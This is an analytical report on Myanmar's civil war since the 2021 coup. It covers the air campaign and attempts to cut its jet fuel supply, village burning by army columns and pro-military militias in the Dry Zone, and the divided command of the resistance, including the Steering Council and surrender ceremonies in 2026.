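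Distance may also make orders easier to obey, though this explanation is plausible rather than documented. Some soldiers turned against the army after seeing the bodies of civilians or the spent cartridges of the troops who had shot them. A pilot sees much less and can more easily believe what his superiors tell him about the target. After the Sinbaungwe attack, pro-military Telegram channels claimed that the aircraft had hit a graduation ceremony for rebel fighters. The explanation applies less to drone operators, whose cameras show them the target, and to paramotor crews, who fly low.

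Several hundred airmen joined the protests of 1988, and air force officers have defected since 2021. Attacking from a distance requires fewer people to obey orders than ground combat does, but each refusal would have a greater effect.

Aircraft also need mechanics, and people or machines to find targets. Russian technicians living in Myanmar maintain the Russian aircraft, which Arnold thinks helps the air force fly so often. Reconnaissance drones now do some of the work of human spotters, guiding artillery and jets. Foreign technicians and suppliers have no relatives in the villages that the military bombs, and the resistance has little to offer them. As the military depends more on them, it has less need for its own soldiers' loyalty but becomes more exposed to foreign sanctions.

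### Attempts to cut off jet fuel

Myanmar imports its jet fuel. In November 2022, Amnesty International and the campaign group Justice For Myanmar showed that multinational companies based in Singapore and Thailand were part of the supply chain. After Western governments sanctioned parts of the chain in 2023, traders began buying and reselling the fuel several times to hide its origin, often through a storage site in Vietnam (Amnesty International, *Jet fuel used in deadly air strikes flowing in on ‘ghost ships’*, 2026).

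From October 2024 most of the fuel came on two tankers, Reef and Noble, which Reuters traced to Iran. Both ships broadcast false positions. In September 2025 Reef's transmitter placed it off southern Iraq while satellite images showed it loading at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Amnesty International also found signs of an Iranian connection but could not confirm who the suppliers were.

The sanctions did not reduce the supply of aviation fuel. Port records show imports of at least 109,604 tonnes in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and the most in any year since the coup. The true amount may be higher, since Reuters estimates that Iran alone delivered about 175,000 tons over 15 months, roughly the total in the port records from all suppliers for 2024 and 2025. In those 15 months the military carried out 1,022 air strikes on civilian targets, more than twice as many as in the previous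 15, according to Reuters' *Iranian deliveries fuel Myanmar junta’s expanding air campaign against civilians* (2026). The fuel made more flights possible, but the military also had more reason to bomb after its defeats of 2024.

Both tankers unloaded at one terminal near Yangon, which a former owner said handled all of Myanmar's jet fuel. Jet fuel spoils easily and needs special storage, so the terminal looks like a weak point. The United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain have imposed sanctions on people and companies connected to it, but deliveries continued.

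War in the Gulf then threatened the fuel supply in a way sanctions had not. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, and within days drivers in Myanmar were queuing for fuel, according to WFP's *Spillover Pathways* (2026). Domestic airlines ran low on jet fuel and suspended routes, DVB reported. The military kept bombing and tried to buy more fuel from Russia. UN investigators whose work covered the year to June 2026 found that its aerial attacks had continued unabated since the elections (IIMM's *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military*).

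ACLED recorded a gradual fall in remote attacks during 2026, but it began in January, before the blockade. The military may have had enough fuel stored, or it may have let the airlines run short first. Drones make the air campaign less vulnerable to fuel shortages because they need no aviation fuel.

### Whether firepower replaced troops

Air support kept a garrison going for a long time in Bhamo, the second-largest town in Kachin State. The KIA and its allies attacked on 4 December 2024 and soon took the airport and several other sites. The remaining troops held out in the large headquarters base of Military Operations Command 21. A KIA spokesman told DVB that they stayed inside while jets and drones supported them (DVB's *Kachin Independence Army claims 30 bombs dropped by regime on Bhamo Township*). The air force made more than 70 strikes in a few days of fighting around the base, according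 to DVB's *Kachin Independence Army faces 70 retaliatory airstrikes as it makes gains*. Drones with thermal cameras and night vision made it much harder for the attackers to advance.

Air support did not break the siege of Bhamo, and supplying the garrison by air was dangerous. On 20 May 2025 the KIA and its allies shot down two supply helicopters, according to Burma News International's *Ongoing prolonged fighting grips Bhamo*. By mid-2025 the KIA and its allies held most of the town.

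Aircraft kept the garrison in Bhamo from falling for more than seven months, but the army regained ground only after more soldiers arrived. A flotilla brought troops and supplies up the river in July and August (Burma News International's *Heavy fighting erupts near airport and Manau Park in Bhamo*). The reinforced garrison counter-attacked in the rainy season, when flooding kept the KIA from digging trenches. KIA fighters had to shelter in houses, which the air force bombed, and they lost positions including the airport (Burma News International's *Clashes escalate at five key locations in Bhamo, says KIA*). The KIA resumed its attacks on 14 January 2026 (DVB's *Kachin Independence Army resumes fight with military*).

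At Falam, in Chin State, air strikes failed to save a much smaller garrison. In March 2025 Chin forces had been besieging the military's last base there, held by a single battalion, for nearly a month. The military sent 40 to 50 soldiers to break the siege and dropped more than 500 bombs in a week, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s junta drops ‘more than 500’ bombs on Chin state town*. It also kept its jammers on, so the Chin forces could not use their drones. The Chin forces took the base in April with small arms. Infantry took part when the military won the town back a year later.

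The army also lost Lashio in August 2024 despite its air power. Rakhine had more air strikes that year than any other state or region, 583 by Nyan Lynn Thit Analytica's count, yet the army lost most of the state. The air force probably bombed Rakhine so heavily because the army was losing there, so the strikes may still have helped, but even that many could not make up for isolated garrisons and missing reinforcements. Arnold adds that the air force had too many places to defend at once.

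The army's recovery in 2025 relied on both firepower and infantry. Arnold describes offensives involving more than 70,000 new conscripts, in which drones, artillery and aircraft hit the defenders before the infantry attacked. Resistance fighters told Reuters that soldiers now attacked in "human waves", each replacing the one who had just died, whereas earlier troops had fled once losses mounted. By then the resistance was also trying to hold towns, which made its fighters easier to bomb than guerrillas who kept moving.

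An army can use bombing to deny territory to an opponent without occupying it. ACLED found that air attacks on clinics, markets and schools were making it harder for resistance groups to build lasting administrations or provide services. In the first quarter of 2026, more than 64 percent of the incidents that Nyan Lynn Thit Analytica recorded were attacks on civilians. Air strikes may be worthwhile for the military even in districts it cannot garrison, because they can stop anyone else from governing there.

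A regime that wants to tax people, draft them or hold a vote needs soldiers and officials on the ground. In late 2025 ACLED described recently retaken areas as "in a state of limbo", with much of the property in ruins, most residents having fled and few services for those who returned. In August 2026 ACLED reported that the military had not yet fully restored its administration in the towns it had recaptured.

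## Village burning and pro-military militias in Sagaing and Magway

Soldiers and allied militiamen have burned villages on a huge scale in central Myanmar, where most people are Bamar, like most of the troops. Unlike air crews, who can bomb a village from a distance, soldiers have to enter it to burn it house by house. Arson destroyed 132,893 homes nationwide between the coup and the end of May 2026, including 80,133 in Sagaing Region, according to the research group Data for Myanmar, whose figures Radio Free Asia published in Burmese.

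### From recruiting ground to battlefield

The Dry Zone, also known as Anyar, covers parts of Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay regions. The military had long recruited there, and the central lowlands had seen no rebellion for decades. When one began in 2021, the army lacked the bases, supply networks, intelligence and knowledge of the ground it needed for offensives there, according to Crisis Group's *Resisting the Resistance* (2022).

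The military had little support in the area. The NLD had won every seat in Sagaing in 2020. When the first new armed groups attacked the security forces in 2021, the regime responded with heavy weapons and bombarded residential areas, according to Crisis Group's *Taking Aim at the Tatmadaw* (2021). The generals could hardly give up the Dry Zone. ACLED points out that it lies between several other conflict zones, close to major military bases and infrastructure planned with China.

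Many of the soldiers sent into the Dry Zone were fighting in their home regions. If a shared background made soldiers refuse orders, these soldiers should have been among the first to refuse. Crisis Group reported low morale and a steady trickle of desertions and defections in early 2022, but the army burned more homes that year than in any other.

### How a column raids a village

Accounts of raids from different years and townships are very similar. A column of 100 to 500 men approaches, sometimes shelling the village first, and most residents run. The soldiers take what they want, burn houses and move on, or they camp in the village and burn it when they leave.

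In Tigyaing township, Sagaing, about 300 troops entered 20 villages in three days and burned more than 400 houses. More than 10,000 people fled, including some from villages the troops had not yet reached, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta raid and burn 20 villages over 3 days*. About 100 soldiers drove more than 1,500 people out of Inn Sa, near Sagaing city, and burned over 370 homes there (*Myanmar junta troops torch 370 homes in Sagaing village*). An army short of infantry can empty a large area with so few soldiers, although it cannot hold the area with them.

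Soldiers also target buildings other than houses. A resident of Inpat, in Khin-U township, said that about 100 soldiers arrived on 2 May 2022, destroyed the school and clinic first, and set fire to the houses in the afternoon (Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Military burns down more than 3,500 civilian houses in April* (2022)). Raids can last for weeks. A column entered three villages in Chaung-U township on 9 May 2026 and was still setting fires on 10 and 11 June, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar junta columns loot and burn three villages in Chaung-U Township*.

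People who stay behind are in the most danger. A woman from Madaya township, in Mandalay Region, told DMG that soldiers arrest and kill anyone they find. In Mingin township in February 2022, soldiers reportedly seized more than 30 villagers as human shields. The most notorious killing in the Dry Zone's first year of war was in Salingyi township on 7 December 2021. According to Crisis Group, soldiers allegedly killed eleven people there, six of them teenagers, and burned the bodies, and some victims may still have been alive when the fire started.

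ACLED counted more than 450 civilian deaths in mass killings by the military in the first half of 2026. Nearly 40 percent of them, roughly 180, were in the Dry Zone.

Many families can't go home after their villages are burned. One village in Chaung-U has burned about six times, a resident told Radio Free Asia, and its people now live in huts on other people's farmland or have left to find work in towns. Food aid stopped long ago. In Salin township, Magway, a few villagers have put up bamboo and tarpaulin shelters in the ruins. The UN had counted 616,500 displaced people in Sagaing by December 2022, according to Radio Free Asia.

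Radio Free Asia reported that the military has denied responsibility for the widespread arson in Sagaing. In 2026 a spokesperson for the new government did not answer the outlet's questions about it.

### Myaing township, summer 2026

Radio Free Asia reported in Burmese on 4 August 2026 that resistance forces controlled oil wells along the border between Myaing and Pauk townships, in Magway Region, and that the military wanted to retake them. A force of about 500 soldiers and Pyu Saw Htee militiamen marched towards the wells.

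Part of the force camped in Thinma village. On the morning of 22 July, troops there fired artillery into nearby Wetpho and killed two residents. Their deaths brought the township's civilian toll to at least 26 in two months (Burma News International's *At Least 26 Civilians Killed in Two Months of Myanmar Junta Offensives*). When the column left Thinma, about 40 of the village's homes burned, Radio Free Asia reported on 3 August. Ten days later, with columns still in several other villages, the outlet put the two-month toll at 29 civilians killed and 332 homes burned.

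On 26 August Radio Free Asia cited a new count by BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor of more than 50 civilians dead, the most of any township in Magway, and more than 370 homes burned. The number of dead had almost doubled in two weeks while the number of homes barely rose, so the two counts may cover different periods. On any of these figures, dozens of civilians died and hundreds of families lost their homes in an advance on a few oil wells.

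### Homes burned, by year and region

Data for Myanmar compiles its figures from media reports and local information teams. It checks large incidents against a NASA database of fires detected by satellite, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta’s arsons destroy over 60,000 civilian houses during two years of coup* (2023). The yearly totals below come from Progressive Voice's *Documenting the Monthly Impact No.1 of Arson Attacks on Civilian Homes* (2026).

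| Period | Homes burned |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,111 |
| 2022 | 46,856 |
| 2023 | 31,728 |
| 2024 | 31,916 |
| 2025 | 9,625 |
| January–February 2026 | 3,092 |
| Total | 125,328 |

December 2022 was the worst month, with 10,562 homes burned. More than 8,700 of them were in Sagaing, according to Burma News International's *Nearly 50,000 homes torched across Myanmar*.

The group attributes 121,485 of the 125,328 homes to the military and its affiliates. It has not confirmed who was responsible for another 3,840, which burned in Buthidaung, Rakhine State, in May 2024. That leaves only three homes in the whole country that anyone else could have burned. But the same publication mentions arson in villages that had strong pro-military militias and that resistance groups attacked, so the count probably misses most of the homes the resistance has burned.

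ISP-Myanmar's *More Than 22,000 Homes and Buildings Torched After the Coup* puts 70 percent of the buildings destroyed by fire or artillery up to May 2022 in Sagaing and 22 percent in Magway. A separate count by Data for Myanmar recorded 47,778 burned homes in Sagaing by the end of February 2023, 79 percent of the national total, and 9,019 in Magway. Sagaing's share had fallen to 60 percent by May 2026 as the burning spread. One village in Myingyan township, Mandalay Region, lost more than 500 homes between December 2025 and February 2026.

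The figures for 2026 don't quite match. Data for Myanmar reported 10,671 homes burned from March to May, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar military’s arson campaign continues despite transition to civilian government* (2026), but Data for Myanmar's running total rose by only 7,565 in those months. If the 10,671 also includes January and February, it matches the running total almost exactly. In that case, Radio Free Asia's total of 17,136 for January to November, which draws partly on such data, might be about 3,000 too high. Even so, soldiers and militiamen burned far more homes in 2026 than in 2025.

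ACLED recorded more direct attacks on civilians in May 2026, two months after the change of command, than in any month since February 2024. Conscription may also have contributed, since it gave the army more of the infantry that raids need. The burning continued at the end of November, when a witness said troops had burned four villages in Chauk township, Magway, in two days.

### The "four cuts" and the genocide ruling

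The army developed the "four cuts" strategy in the 1960s to fight communist and Karen rebels. The aim is to cut insurgents off from the food, money, intelligence and recruits they get from villagers. In the classic version, soldiers ordered people to move to sites the army could guard. They then treated the emptied countryside as enemy territory, destroyed houses and crops, and might shoot anyone they found there. By the mid-1970s this had helped clear rebels from the Irrawaddy delta and the hills north of Yangon, and the army later used it in the borderlands.

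Much of what army columns do in Sagaing and Magway fits the doctrine. Burning houses removes places to store rice and shelter fighters, and the resistance controlled the oil wells at Myaing. Villagers in Sagaing told Radio Free Asia that the fires were part of a strategy to crush the opposition.

But the army lacks the troops and bases to keep the displaced people under guard, which was the other half of the old method. Most scatter to fields, monasteries and relatives' houses, where fighters can still reach them. Some fires are set for simpler reasons, such as revenge or to cover up looting. The doctrine is a better explanation of why commanders order or tolerate burning than of each raid.

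The military's best-known campaign against villages targeted the Rohingya. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Gambia, that Myanmar had committed genocide against them in northern Rakhine State during the "clearance operations" of 2017. Most of the findings passed by nine votes to six (Ziegler, *ICJ found that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya*, 2026). It was the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide (AFP, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026).

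Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judgment is final and Myanmar cannot appeal. Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). The ruling does not cover the war in central Myanmar. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. That would be hard to show for a mostly Bamar army burning Bamar villages, but such attacks can still be war crimes or crimes against humanity.

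### Who joins the Pyu Saw Htee

Pyu Saw Htee was a semi-mythical early king of Bagan who, according to the Burmese chronicles, killed a giant bird, a boar, a tiger and a flying squirrel that were terrorizing his people. In 1955 the government gave his name to village militias that were supposed to take over routine security work from the army. Many served local politicians of the ruling party instead, and the army tried to disband them after it took power in 1958.

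The present militias began differently. After the coup, the regime first hired mobs, an old method. On 25 February 2021, hundreds of men attacked protesters and residents in central Yangon with clubs and slingshots, but residents caught at least 22 of them and held them for most of the day. Men hired for such attacks were also unsafe in their own neighbourhoods.

According to Crisis Group, people who supported the military, or feared being seen as supporters, then began to organize for their own protection. Early reports of these groups came from Mingin, the only township in Sagaing that the military's party, the USDP, had won in 2015. Many members were USDP supporters, army veterans and Buddhist nationalists who had campaigned together against the NLD in 2020. The military later trained and armed the groups. Crisis Group compares their origins to those of the vigilantes who attacked the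 Rohingya in 2016 and 2017, who also formed locally before getting the military's support.

Others joined for money or under pressure. In *Cannon fodder*, Ye Mon describes an unemployed 26-year-old from a poor farming family in Bago Region whose uncle promised him a legal gun and good pay. His militia had about 30 fighters, the oldest aged 50. Some members of such groups deserted because of the poor pay and the danger. Some villagers elsewhere say soldiers and militiamen threatened to cut off their food and water or seize their houses unless they joined.

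Nobody has a reliable count of the pro-military militias, known as Pyu Saw Htee. Sagaing's chief minister reportedly claimed in early 2022 that the authorities had raised 77 militias and given them some 2,000 weapons, or about 26 each. Michaels wrote in 2025 that there were hundreds of Pyu Saw Htee groups, which varied widely in size and independence. People use the name for any civilian who helps the regime, and sometimes for USDP members and veterans who belong to no militia, which makes the movement look larger and better organized than it is.

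The pro-military militias were poorly armed at first. Police handed out old, confiscated flintlock guns because the military did not know whom it could trust and feared arming its opponents. The military gave some members two weeks of training. Michaels reports that by 2025 it had given better arms and advanced training to some of its local allies, which include Pa-O and Shanni forces as well as these militias.

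On 21 November 2026 the military also armed 23 former resistance fighters, who joined militias in Sagaing township, sources close to the military told DVB (*Military arms 23 former resistance fighters as pro-regime militias in Sagaing Region* (2026)). They were among 35 fighters who had surrendered in September, and what happened to the other 12 is unknown. The men had operated outside the NUG's command, and a resident said they changed sides because their own groups were investigating them for misusing funds. On 18 November, state media had shown 195 alleged resistance fighters returning to their families at a ceremony in Mandalay, but did not report when or where they had surrendered.

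### Informers and revenge

In the first months of the armed uprising, resistance groups began killing people they suspected of helping the regime. By January 2022 they had assassinated more than 1,000 alleged regime supporters, according to a researcher who tracked violent incidents for Crisis Group's briefing. Almost 200 were known or rumoured to have militia links. The same researcher counted more than 220 suspected informants killed since the coup, most often in the Dry Zone.

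In Pauk township, next to Myaing, each side's violence led to more from the other. In May 2021 a new militia circulated a pamphlet listing 21 opponents it would capture "dead or alive", according to a resistance leader whose name was on it. Resistance fighters made the militia's members priority targets. On 25 May they reportedly killed a USDP organizer, and five days later a government clerk. Soldiers and police, allegedly with militiamen, then burned most of the 250 homes in a nearby village. Two elderly residents who could not flee died in their homes. A local militia leader denied that his men took part, and said that resistance fighters tried to kill him at home on 12 June.

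That September, militiamen and three police officers allegedly abducted, tortured and killed a resistance leader in Pauk. Resistance fighters then seized a 23-year-old man whom they accused of taking part, tortured him and posted a video of his confession.

Some killings on both sides involved whole families. In Taze township, Sagaing, resistance fighters reportedly killed an alleged militia leader, his wife, two of his children and a five-year-old grandchild. His surviving daughter and her husband, both police officers, reportedly led a raid on the village the next day and burned 15 houses belonging to NLD members.

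The resistance also killed people on its own side. In February 2022 a local group in Ayadaw township shot a poet and well-known democracy activist in front of his children. The group insisted, against all the evidence, that he had helped the regime. Sixteen local organizations, including the NLD's township branch, called for the killers to stand trial once the country was "back in the hands of the people".

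Crisis Group holds the regime's troops responsible for the vast majority of the violence. The NUG issued rules of engagement but could not enforce them on so many separate groups. Crisis Group hoped that village elders and monks, who traditionally settle disputes, might restrain the killing, but in 2022 many armed men were ignoring them.

The killings also separated people by political allegiance. Before the coup, NLD and USDP supporters often lived in the same village. In the worst-affected areas, anyone who disagreed with the majority now had to go along with it, leave or risk assassination. Most villages backed the resistance, and the few that backed the regime were mainly USDP or nationalist strongholds, or places where the army housed veterans.

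### Whether terror breaks the resistance

At first, the army's terror clearly helped the resistance grow. People in the Dry Zone took up arms because soldiers had shot protesters, and the PDFs grew fastest while the burning was getting worse. The army burned about 107,000 homes from 2022 to 2024, excluding Buthidaung, and still suffered the worst defeats in its history. By late 2024, USIP thought that national unity in opposition to the military might be at an all-time high.

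Most of those defeats, however, took place in the borderlands. In the Dry Zone, where the army burned the most, PDFs took few towns. Burning may have weakened them there, but they were also short of weapons, so the difference between the two regions is poor evidence either way.

The four cuts are meant to work even if villagers hate the army. A family that has lost its house and rice may support the resistance more strongly than before but have nothing left to give it, so terror could increase sympathy for the resistance while weakening it. The fall in volunteers by November 2026 fits this explanation, but conscription, emigration and the loss of arms supplies from the Wa could also account for it. Nobody has been able to survey opinion in the burned villages.

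The repeated raids suggest that burning has not given the army lasting control. If troops held the village in Chaung-U, they would have had little reason to burn it six times.

### Whether militias can replace soldiers

In 2022 the militias could not replace soldiers. In hostile areas, they often needed soldiers to protect them instead of freeing soldiers for other work. Crisis Group judged that the strategy had largely failed because the militias attracted attacks that the army was too stretched to prevent. Resistance fighters captured and disarmed several militias and repeatedly attacked a village in Pale township that hosted militia training courses.

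The militias were more useful alongside troops. Militiamen knew the paths and could tell soldiers which families supported the resistance. They walked at the front of columns, where the danger was greatest, and accompanied police sent to arrest or kill dissidents. At Myaing in 2026 they also took part in an offensive beyond their own villages, but with soldiers and artillery. The army recovered in 2025 after conscripting tens of thousands of men, which it would hardly have needed to do if militias could do the same job.

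Militiamen may be harder to win over than conscripts. A conscript can surrender and say that the army forced him to serve, but a militiaman's neighbours know if he burned their houses. Militiamen who have killed or informed on their neighbours would have much more to fear if the regime fell than those who have not. But in October 2021, militia members from a village in Tilin township, Magway, handed their flintlocks to a local resistance force and joined it.

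## Divided command in the resistance

The NUG could not stop local groups from killing suspected informers, and it has also struggled to get them to follow military orders. ACLED has registered more than 1,200 armed groups in the war and calls it the most fragmented conflict in the world (The Manila Times, 2026). Some resistance fighters answer to the NUG, some to an ethnic army, and many only to the leader of their own group.

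### Who commands whom

In October 2021 the NUG set up a Central Command and Coordination Committee, meant to put the whole war under one chain of command. Myanmar Now's *NUG establishes chain of command in fight against regime* describes a plan for five regional commands, plus battalions directly under the NUG's defence ministry. The KIA, the Karenni and Chin organizations and a students' army joined the committee. The KNU did not, so the NUG negotiated a separate joint command with it for Karen areas.

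The NUG and its allies ended up with three regional commands instead of five. According to Mizzima, the NUG's defence minister, Yee Mon, told PDF soldiers that senior EAO leaders led all three and that PDFs had to follow their chain of command. Most of the NUG's battalions therefore formally take orders in the field from another organization's officers.

USIP (2022) distinguished several kinds of post-coup group:

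| Kind of group | Who directs it | Size in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs loyal to the NUG | Regional commands shared with EAOs | Most of about 300 battalions |
| PDFs in ethnic areas | The local EAO or its allies | The rest of the 300 |
| Local Defence Forces | Their own leaders | 401 groups, at least 30,000 people |
| People's Defence Teams | The NUG, which formed them | Teams in 250 of 330 townships |

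A PDF battalion was supposed to have 200 to 500 troops. The PDFs had about 65,000 fighters, an average of just under 220 per battalion, so many battalions were probably below the minimum. The NUG had informal links with 354 of the Local Defence Forces and had converted about 100 others into PDFs.

The limits of this system became a public issue in February 2024, when the army retook most of Kawlin, a town in Sagaing that resistance forces had captured three months earlier. In DVB's *National Unity Government lacks chain of command, states analysts*, the NUG's spokesman said the NUG had built a chain of command but he "wouldn't say it's perfect". Some groups stayed outside the system because nobody had given them a workable place in it. Bo Zero, who led a guerrilla group from Mandalay Region, said fighters in central Myanmar were ready to follow instructions if leaders would give them.

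In May 2023, 173 local groups from 28 townships met at a Sagaing forum and agreed to form a regional council. Sagaing now has an interim government, and Mandalay has an interim governing council. Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher expect such bodies to gain autonomy while the NUG's influence over them shrinks.

### Money, weapons and obedience

Many PDFs get neither pay nor weapons from the NUG, and the public donations it relies on are shrinking, according to Michaels. The NUG therefore has little to withhold when one of these units ignores its orders.

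Local Defence Forces have funded themselves from the start, mostly with donations from their communities and from Burmese people abroad. In *Funding the People's Defence Forces in Myanmar*, McCartan describes fundraising methods ranging from crowdfunding to taxes on natural resources. Donors can stop giving to a group that behaves badly, but a group that can tax a road or an oil well depends much less on public goodwill and can also do without the NUG.

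ACLED found in 2024 that different groups were setting up checkpoints and collecting taxes on the same trade routes, which increasingly burdened residents and could reduce public support. Sumlut and Zulueta-Fülscher also mention reports of corruption and abuse of power in local bodies linked to the NUG.

### Clashes and failures of coordination

ACLED recorded 306 clashes between resistance groups from the coup to late 2024. These clashes made up less than 1 percent of all political violence in that period, and cooperation was far more common. About 77 percent of the clashes were between ethnic armies, mostly in Shan State, and some of those armies had not joined the uprising. Only 7 percent were between PDFs and Local Defence Forces.

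The most damaging split among groups that emerged from the uprising was in Chin State. Eighteen local forces formed there after the coup, usually two to a township, one for the town and one for the local ethnic group. Together with the Chin National Front, they captured seven towns. In December 2023, six of the local forces formed the Chin Brotherhood with the Arakan Army's backing, while the rest stayed in the Chinland Council, which the Chin National Front leads.

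The two sides disagreed about whether and how to set up new governing bodies, and about how much power the Chin National Front should have. The front also accused the Brotherhood of being willing to give up Paletwa, in southern Chin State, in return for the Arakan Army's support. In June 2024 they fought over Matupi, a town on the route between northern and southern Chin State, and mediation in Delhi failed.

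By late 2024 ACLED had counted 24 clashes between resistance groups in Chin State, compared with 242 cases of cooperation against the military. The rival alliances had each taken three more towns since the split, so the division had slowed their advance but not stopped it. It may have harmed them more once the army returned in strength. In a July 2026 headline, DMG attributed the loss of northern Chin State to poor leadership and disunity. Fighters retreating from Falam that year had blamed a lack of ammunition, which a united Chin command would also have struggled to obtain.

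In central Myanmar, disputes between resistance groups are more often about revenue. Groups had already fought deadly clashes with each other over the oil wells at Myaing before the army marched on the wells in July 2026, according to ACLED.

Allies have also failed to coordinate even when they were not fighting each other. After the earthquake of 28 March 2025, the NUG announced a pause in fighting so that rescuers could work. But its three closest ethnic allies, the KNU, the Karenni forces and the Chin National Front, launched new assaults. Michaels took this as an alarming sign of how far their interests diverged.

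ACLED's 2024 analysis found that ethnic armies generally did not extend their cooperation with PDFs into the central plains, although the KIA had gone further than most. The ethnic armies would have been exposed to aircraft there, did not know the ground well, and would have had to find the means to govern whatever they captured. A joint headquarters could have helped with planning but would not have removed these obstacles.

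### The Spring Revolution Alliance

On 15 December 2025, 19 groups announced the Spring Revolution Alliance. It grew out of talks among seven groups that May and mainly sought groups that were under neither the NUG nor an ethnic army. The alliance includes the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force, the Bamar People's Liberation Army, the Chin Brotherhood, the Student Armed Force and several groups from Sagaing and Magway. Its spokesmen told DVB that it had around 10,000 members, but Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Spring Revolution Alliance* (2025) gives their figure as nearly 15,000.

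In the Spring Revolution Alliance, a committee representing all the member groups decides on plans and operations. One of the alliance's aims was to keep small groups from having to surrender one at a time. Its spokesman, the Karenni commander Khun Bedu, called the alliance "not yet a nationwide army" in Progressive Voice's *What Is the New Spring Revolution Alliance?* (2025).

Mathieson thought the alliance had connected its members in ways the NUG had not managed since 2021. Many had trained with the Arakan Army or its partners in the Brotherhood Alliance, so they had powerful patrons and some shared experience. But their alliance also added another command to those of the NUG and the ethnic armies. Shan Herald Agency for News' *Spring Revolution Alliance* describes another new alliance, the Nationwide Revolutionary Alliance, which was formed in August 2025 and was also trying to unite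 scattered groups in the centre.

### The Steering Council

The second attempt began at the leadership level with the Steering Council for the Emergence of a Federal Democratic Union, formed on 30 March 2026. Its six founding members are the NUG, the committee of ousted lawmakers, the KNU, the KIO, the Karenni National Progressive Party and the Chin National Front. The lawmakers' committee, the KNU and the Karenni party had walked out of an earlier consultative council only four months before. That council had deadlocked over a transitional constitution, partly because some politicians wanted elected members of parliament to have priority in drafting it.

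SCEF's founders pledged in their *Announcement by the Steering Council* (2026) to lead and coordinate the military and political activities of "all revolutionary forces". They agreed on six aims, including removing the military from politics, putting all armed forces under an elected civilian government, replacing the 2008 constitution and setting up a system of transitional justice. Members are to follow "one policy, one strategy" and decide collectively. The announcement does not provide for a common budget, a common arms supply or a penalty for any member that departs from joint decisions, all of which the NUG lacked when it tried to command the PDFs.

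On 7 August the council chose the KIO and the KNU as co-chairs and the NUG as secretary, which fairly reflects who has the troops. The arrangement is also a change for the KIO, which had kept its political distance from the NUG since 2022. Burma News International's *Myanmar Resistance Coalition SCEF Expands as Central Bamar Regions Join* (2026) reports that the Sagaing and Mandalay regional bodies agreed to join that month, which would bring the membership to eight. The PDFs are to have a role in the council's military command committee.

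In August, PDF commanders said they were moving from defensive war to a "strategic offensive", while ACLED reported that resistance groups were giving up large coordinated offensives and returning to guerrilla warfare because of their losses.

The Arakan Army held online talks with the council on 23 July but was not a member, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Holds Virtual Summit with Opposition Steering Council* (2026). The Spring Revolution Alliance had also held only preliminary talks. The MNDAA and TNLA have ceasefires with the military.

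Zaw Wai Soe, the NUG's health and education minister, wrote in an August article for DVB that the council could be the most important turning point for the resistance since the coup. He recalled the Democratic Alliance of Burma, which brought the KNU, the KIO and a students' army together after the 1988 uprising. It broke up after the KIO signed a ceasefire with the junta in 1994.

The KIO now co-chairs the new council, and the regime is again offering separate talks. In September 2026 the council's members refused them and insisted on negotiations that include everyone, according to Burma News International's *Ethnic Armed Groups in Myanmar Reject Junta Peace Overtures, Vow Coalition Unity* (2026). If the KIO accepted separate talks, the council would lose its strongest army and the PDFs in Sagaing would lose their main supplier.

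### Bo Nagar's surrender

The regime treats the PDFs differently from the ethnic armies. Min Aung Hlaing announced on 31 July 2026 that 13 ethnic armed organizations had joined his peace talks. According to ACLED, none of them were fighting the military. He demands that the PDFs surrender and has not invited them to negotiate. State media promise fighters who "return to the legal fold" a welcome, support and cash for their weapons. The NUG has made soldiers a similar offer.

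The best-known person to accept is Bo Nagar, whose real name is Naing Lin. He led the formation of the PDF in Pale township, Sagaing, which became the Myanmar Royal Dragon Army in 2022. CNI's *What could happen to the revolution after Bo Nagar’s surrender* describes how he turned it into an independent force, the Burma National Revolutionary Army (BNRA), in 2023.

Tension between Bo Nagar's BNRA and NUG units had been growing since 2025 over claims that his men extorted money at checkpoints. On 12 February 2026, BNRA members shot a PDF fighter dead in a dispute over a weapon. PDF units attacked the BNRA on 17 February. DVB's *Ten resistance members killed in Sagaing Region’s Pale Township* reports that, by Bo Nagar's account, the attack killed at least 10 of his men. The next day he contacted an army camp, and helicopters flew him and members of his family out.

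The NUG's spokesman said that Bo Nagar seemed to have been in constant contact with the military, and that the NUG had received reports of child rape and other crimes by some BNRA members, including Bo Nagar. DVB's *A resistance leader in Myanmar turns himself in to the army*, an Associated Press report, notes that Bo Nagar was in army custody and unavailable for comment. The speed of the airlift suggests that the two sides already had a way to contact each other. But he had fought the army for years and left one day after other resistance forces attacked him, so the feud is the simplest explanation for the timing.

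Few of his men followed him. The regime said that his deputy and five others surrendered on 20 February, while the NUG claimed that about 150 BNRA members had joined the PDF or given it their weapons. More than 100 troops then attacked Pale and the neighbouring township, and a PDF member told DVB that the troops were looking for the remaining BNRA fighters.

### Surrender ceremonies

On 19 March the regime presented 453 men and 53 women in Mandalay as the "first-ever mass defection" from the PDF. The PDF called it propaganda. If all 506 had been PDF members, they would have made up less than 1 percent of the movement's claimed strength in 2022.

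State media reported more surrender ceremonies, with 203 people in Mandalay on 7 September and 23 in Taungoo, Bago Region, on 25 September. The regime said the PDF had recruited the 23 by force. The Mandalay group may overlap with the 322 surrenders the regime claimed for late August and early September, so adding up the announcements could count some people twice.

Resistance groups told Burma News International that the people in the September broadcasts were not real PDF members. Zay Ya, a former air force sergeant who joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, noted that such reports had increased just after 2 September, when the KIA ambushed a military flotilla near Bhamo and captured more than 100 people. The ambush may explain the timing of the September broadcasts but not the ceremony in March.

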